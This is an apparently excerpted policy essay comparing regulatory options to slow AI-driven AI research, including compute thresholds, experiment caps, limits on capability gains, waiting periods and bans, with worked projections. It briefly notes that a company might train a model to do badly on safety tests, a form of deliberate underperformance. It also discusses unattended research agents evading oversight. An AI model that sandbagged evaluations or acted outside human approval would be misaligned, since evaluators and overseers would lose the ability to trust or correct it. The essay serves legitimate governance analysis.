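The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses a threshold of this kind. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally covers any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. Even with their own employees' approval, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* adds that companies could still alter a system to disable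 it or remove dangerous capabilities. Both versions of the bill are in committee.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research and limit the scale of training. The restriction on research would apply whether or not the researchers use AI tools.

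Inspectors can count chips, but they would also need a company's job logs to enforce a cap on experiments. The company could mislabel its experiments, split a large run into parts that each stay below the threshold, or rent chips in a country without a cap.

Better software also weakens any fixed cap. If software efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today will take a third as many next year and will fall below the threshold without being any less capable. If software improves four times as fast, the model will take about an eightieth as many (3⁴ = 81). A government could keep lowering the threshold, and the House bill provides for yearly adjustments, but a threshold that falls eightyfold a year would soon apply to small companies and universities.

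MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict the research that makes software better. MIRI's researchers believe the treaty would be enough if countries adopted it today, but they acknowledge that new ways of developing AI could weaken it and that countries lack the political will to adopt it.

A cap on experiments slows software progress more directly. In the growth equation with α = 0.5, halving experiment compute slows software progress by 29%, whether people or agents design the experiments.

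### Limits on each gain in capability

A government could also limit the gains themselves. For example, it could forbid a laboratory from training or using a model that scores more than 5 index points above the last one that outside evaluators had cleared. The laboratory would have to wait for evaluation and safety work to catch up before it trained or used a stronger model.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Having a laboratory's own staff approve everything would not meet this standard, because Amodei defines pacing as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with third-party evaluators to confirm it. People still directed the research at his company when he wrote this, but he said AI's help was already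 the main cause of faster progress.

On 30 November the head of Anthropic published an outline for a federal law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the outline's fifth principle, which would let authorities block the training or deployment of a model if its capabilities exceed certain limits and its safeguards have not improved to match. This would also apply to AI self-improvement that humans approve.

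An older proposal bases the limit on dangerous capabilities instead of the size of the gain. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which a developer pauses certain research whenever a model fails a set of safety evaluations, and other developers hear about it and pause too. A laboratory could improve its models very quickly under this scheme as long as they kept passing. A limit on gains would take effect earlier, but it would also stop some models that turned out to be harmless.

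To check compliance, evaluators would have to test unreleased models, including those that a company uses only for its own research. A company might train a model to do badly on the tests or describe a strong model as an unfinished experiment. Amodei wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but reports that companies have so far given evaluators less access than that, partly to protect their intellectual property.

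Under Amodei's fourth principle, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that he would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests. He presents the wait as a way to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but it would apply no matter how much autonomy the model had, even if a researcher only wanted it to write a few lines of training code.

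Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, and has also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The delay is commercially substantial, but it may set capabilities back by less than six weeks of progress, because researchers can keep improving the training methods until January.

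The waiting period has a similar weakness, because research continues with the previous model during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The forecast rests on many uncertain assumptions, but it gives good reason to doubt that the wait alone would gain a year or two.

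A company could also shorten the effective wait by using an early version of a model before its training officially ended, or by describing capability research as alignment work. Some research is both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and a better research assistant.

### Bans on AI help with AI research

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, sets four safety conditions. starship006 (2024), a blogger who reviewed the plan, lists the first as "No AIs improving AIs". The condition doesn't mention autonomy, so taken literally it would forbid a researcher from using a model that writes training code, even if she checked every line. It would also forbid some ordinary training methods in which one model grades another's answers.

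The Sanders–Casar bill comes close to such a ban. Teknofilo reports that the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and several "precursor" capabilities, including the ability to improve autonomously and the ability to substantially accelerate AI research. A model that only assists people could have that last ability. If METR is right about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, the company's current models may already have it, depending on how a court reads "substantially".

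Willison (2026) quotes a narrower idea from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. Only the laboratory with the top-ranked model would be forbidden to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else could use it. Howard argues that, by definition, the frontier then doesn't advance. But the second-ranked laboratory could use the top model to build a better one. The ban would then apply to that laboratory, and the former leader could use the new model to overtake it. The idea would help to prevent one company from pulling far ahead, which Howard also wants, but the frontier could still move quickly. Howard doesn't want to slow AI self-improvement himself, but he thinks a company that does should accept this limit.

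Bans are hard to enforce. A laboratory's records would show whether its agents were running experiments, and employees could report violations. But a researcher could ask a chatbot for help with what looks like ordinary programming, or run a freely available model on her own computer. An inspector could seldom prove from the finished code that AI had written it.

A broad ban has the opposite problem, since it would prohibit a lot of harmless work. Programmers everywhere use AI, and the same tool can speed up a payment system or a training run. starship006 called the plan's conditions fairly costly and expected the measures behind them to be unpopular.

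Supporters could narrow the ban to research that aims to make frontier models more capable, as Anthropic does with its 14-day wait. They could also ban only AI help that raises labour uplift above some level, such as 2. Either version would leave most programmers unaffected. But the first gives companies a reason to relabel their research, and the second depends on a quantity that nobody measures well. A ban that stopped a handful of large laboratories from using agents to run experiments would be easier to enforce than a ban on all AI help, and it would probably remove much of the speed-up.

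### One laboratory under each rule

A laboratory's staff might approve every experiment and training run while its capability index rises by 37.5 points a year, 2.5 times the old rate of 15. If software and training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress, and training compute still adds 7.5 points a year, software now adds 30, four times as much as before. With α = 0.5, this requires a labour uplift of 16, which people can reach while still doing up to 6% of the original work themselves.

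| Rule | What the laboratory must do | Pace at first, compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy rule alone | Keep approving experiments and training runs | 2.5 |
| Freeze on training compute | Stop making its training runs larger | 2 |
| 60-day wait | Do its research with older models | About 2.1 |
| Cap on experiments | Cut experiment compute to a sixteenth | 1 |
| Limit on gains | Improve by at most 5 points in each four-month review period | 1 |
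| Ban on AI help | Do all its research by hand | 1 or less |

The autonomy rule changes nothing because the laboratory already complies. The freeze on training compute removes 7.5 points a year but leaves the 30 points that come from software.

The figure for the wait assumes that each index point adds 9% to labour uplift, the average that Cunningham and colleagues' comparison implies. With a 60-day wait, the laboratory's researchers use models about 5 points weaker than they otherwise would, so uplift falls by a factor of about 1.6 and software progress slows by a factor of 1.25. Anthropic's 14-day wait would lower the pace only from 2.5 to 2.4. The 9% is probably too high, in which case both waits would slow progress even less.

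Cutting experiment compute to a sixteenth exactly offsets the 16-fold uplift, but only if α = 0.5. No cap on experiments would restore the old pace if labour can easily replace them, while a milder cap would be enough if it can't.

The ban could push the pace below the old rate because the laboratory has used up the easier ideas. After a year at its current speed, its software would be 27 times better than on the old trend. If β is 0.3, unaided researchers would then improve software at 37% of the old rate, and the overall pace would be about 0.7 times the old one.

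The limit on gains works most directly, but its effect depends on how long reviews take. The laboratory gains 5 points in about seven weeks and must then wait for the evaluators. If they finished within those seven weeks, perhaps because AI helped them or the company pressed them, the limit would not slow the laboratory. So the rule needs a minimum review period as well as a maximum gain.

The rule also restricts models but not research, so staff could keep collecting improvements during each review. After a year, they might have up to 22.5 points' worth of unused improvements. If the government then dropped the rule, the next model could improve by as much as models used to in 18 months. The real stockpile would probably be smaller, because some ideas can't be tested without a stronger model.

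This is a good reason to combine the limit on gains with a cap on experiments. Suppose the government also cut the laboratory's experiment compute by three quarters. Software progress would halve. The laboratory would find 22.5 points' worth of improvements a year and use 15, so the stockpile would grow by at most 7.5 points a year instead of 22.5. The cap would also slow the research even if the company disguised a model's true score.

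### Late readings, rivals and delayed benefits

Pace is hard to measure quickly, so a rule that requires proof of acceleration may take effect months late. Compute caps and waiting periods avoid this delay because they depend on how much computing power a company uses or when it finishes a model. A limit on gains needs only the scores of two models, but those scores can be wrong. If the measured gain can be off by 3 points either way, a 5-point limit might stop a true gain of just over 2 points or allow one of almost 8.

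A limit of 10 points every eight months would allow the same average pace, and a 3-point error would matter less. But a laboratory could make a bigger jump before anyone reviewed it. Regulators could set the legal limit at 10 points and require a safety check at 5. A company would still dispute a close result, so the law would need to specify who decides and whether work may continue during an appeal.

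Rivals are a harder problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. Suppose the laboratory in the example is four months ahead of a rival that also improves by 37.5 points a year. If only the leader returns to the old pace, the rival catches up in less than seven months, and the frontier then advances at 37.5 points a year again. One company therefore gains little time by slowing down unless others do too.

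Amodei (2026) argues for a national law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because it could bind every company in the country. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. He considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. MIRI's treaty would include China from the start and rely heavily on verification, because the American and Chinese governments don't trust each other. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree.

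Agreement is still a long way off. President Trump has resisted strict regulation, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest in legislation after Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may not welcome it. Casar responded to Amodei's outline by saying that "laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

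Slower progress also harms people who would have benefited from better AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. However, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue that limits on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move staff and computing power to other work. They could help hospitals and factories use existing models, build specialised scientific tools, or do the safety research that would let AI research speed up again.

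That reply is convincing for a narrow limit on research that makes frontier models more capable, but less so for a pause like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop companies from fine-tuning large models even for medical research. Fist and Khan would set thresholds only for activities that pose severe risks, and they warn that a government that waits for a crisis may adopt something much cruder.

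### Keeping an autonomy condition

A law that limits compute and capability gains could still require people to approve experiments and training runs. Those limits slow the laboratory, but they don't make anyone check whether a flawed model is shaping its successor. They would also do little about an unattended agent that progressed slowly with little compute.

The law should treat autonomy and pace as separate triggers, as Anthropic's policy and the Sanders–Casar bill do. Otherwise it would not cover the laboratory in the example. An inspector can also check some facts about autonomy during a visit, such as whether a person approved a training run and can explain it, while experts are still arguing about the pace.

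A limit on pace would also make the autonomy condition easier to obey. In an unrestricted race, every hour a researcher spends on an approval reduces her company's lead. Under the 5-point limit, the laboratory does seven weeks' worth of research and then waits about ten more weeks for the review to end. Its staff could spend those weeks reading logs, repeating suspicious experiments and questioning the agents' results without delaying the company's next model.
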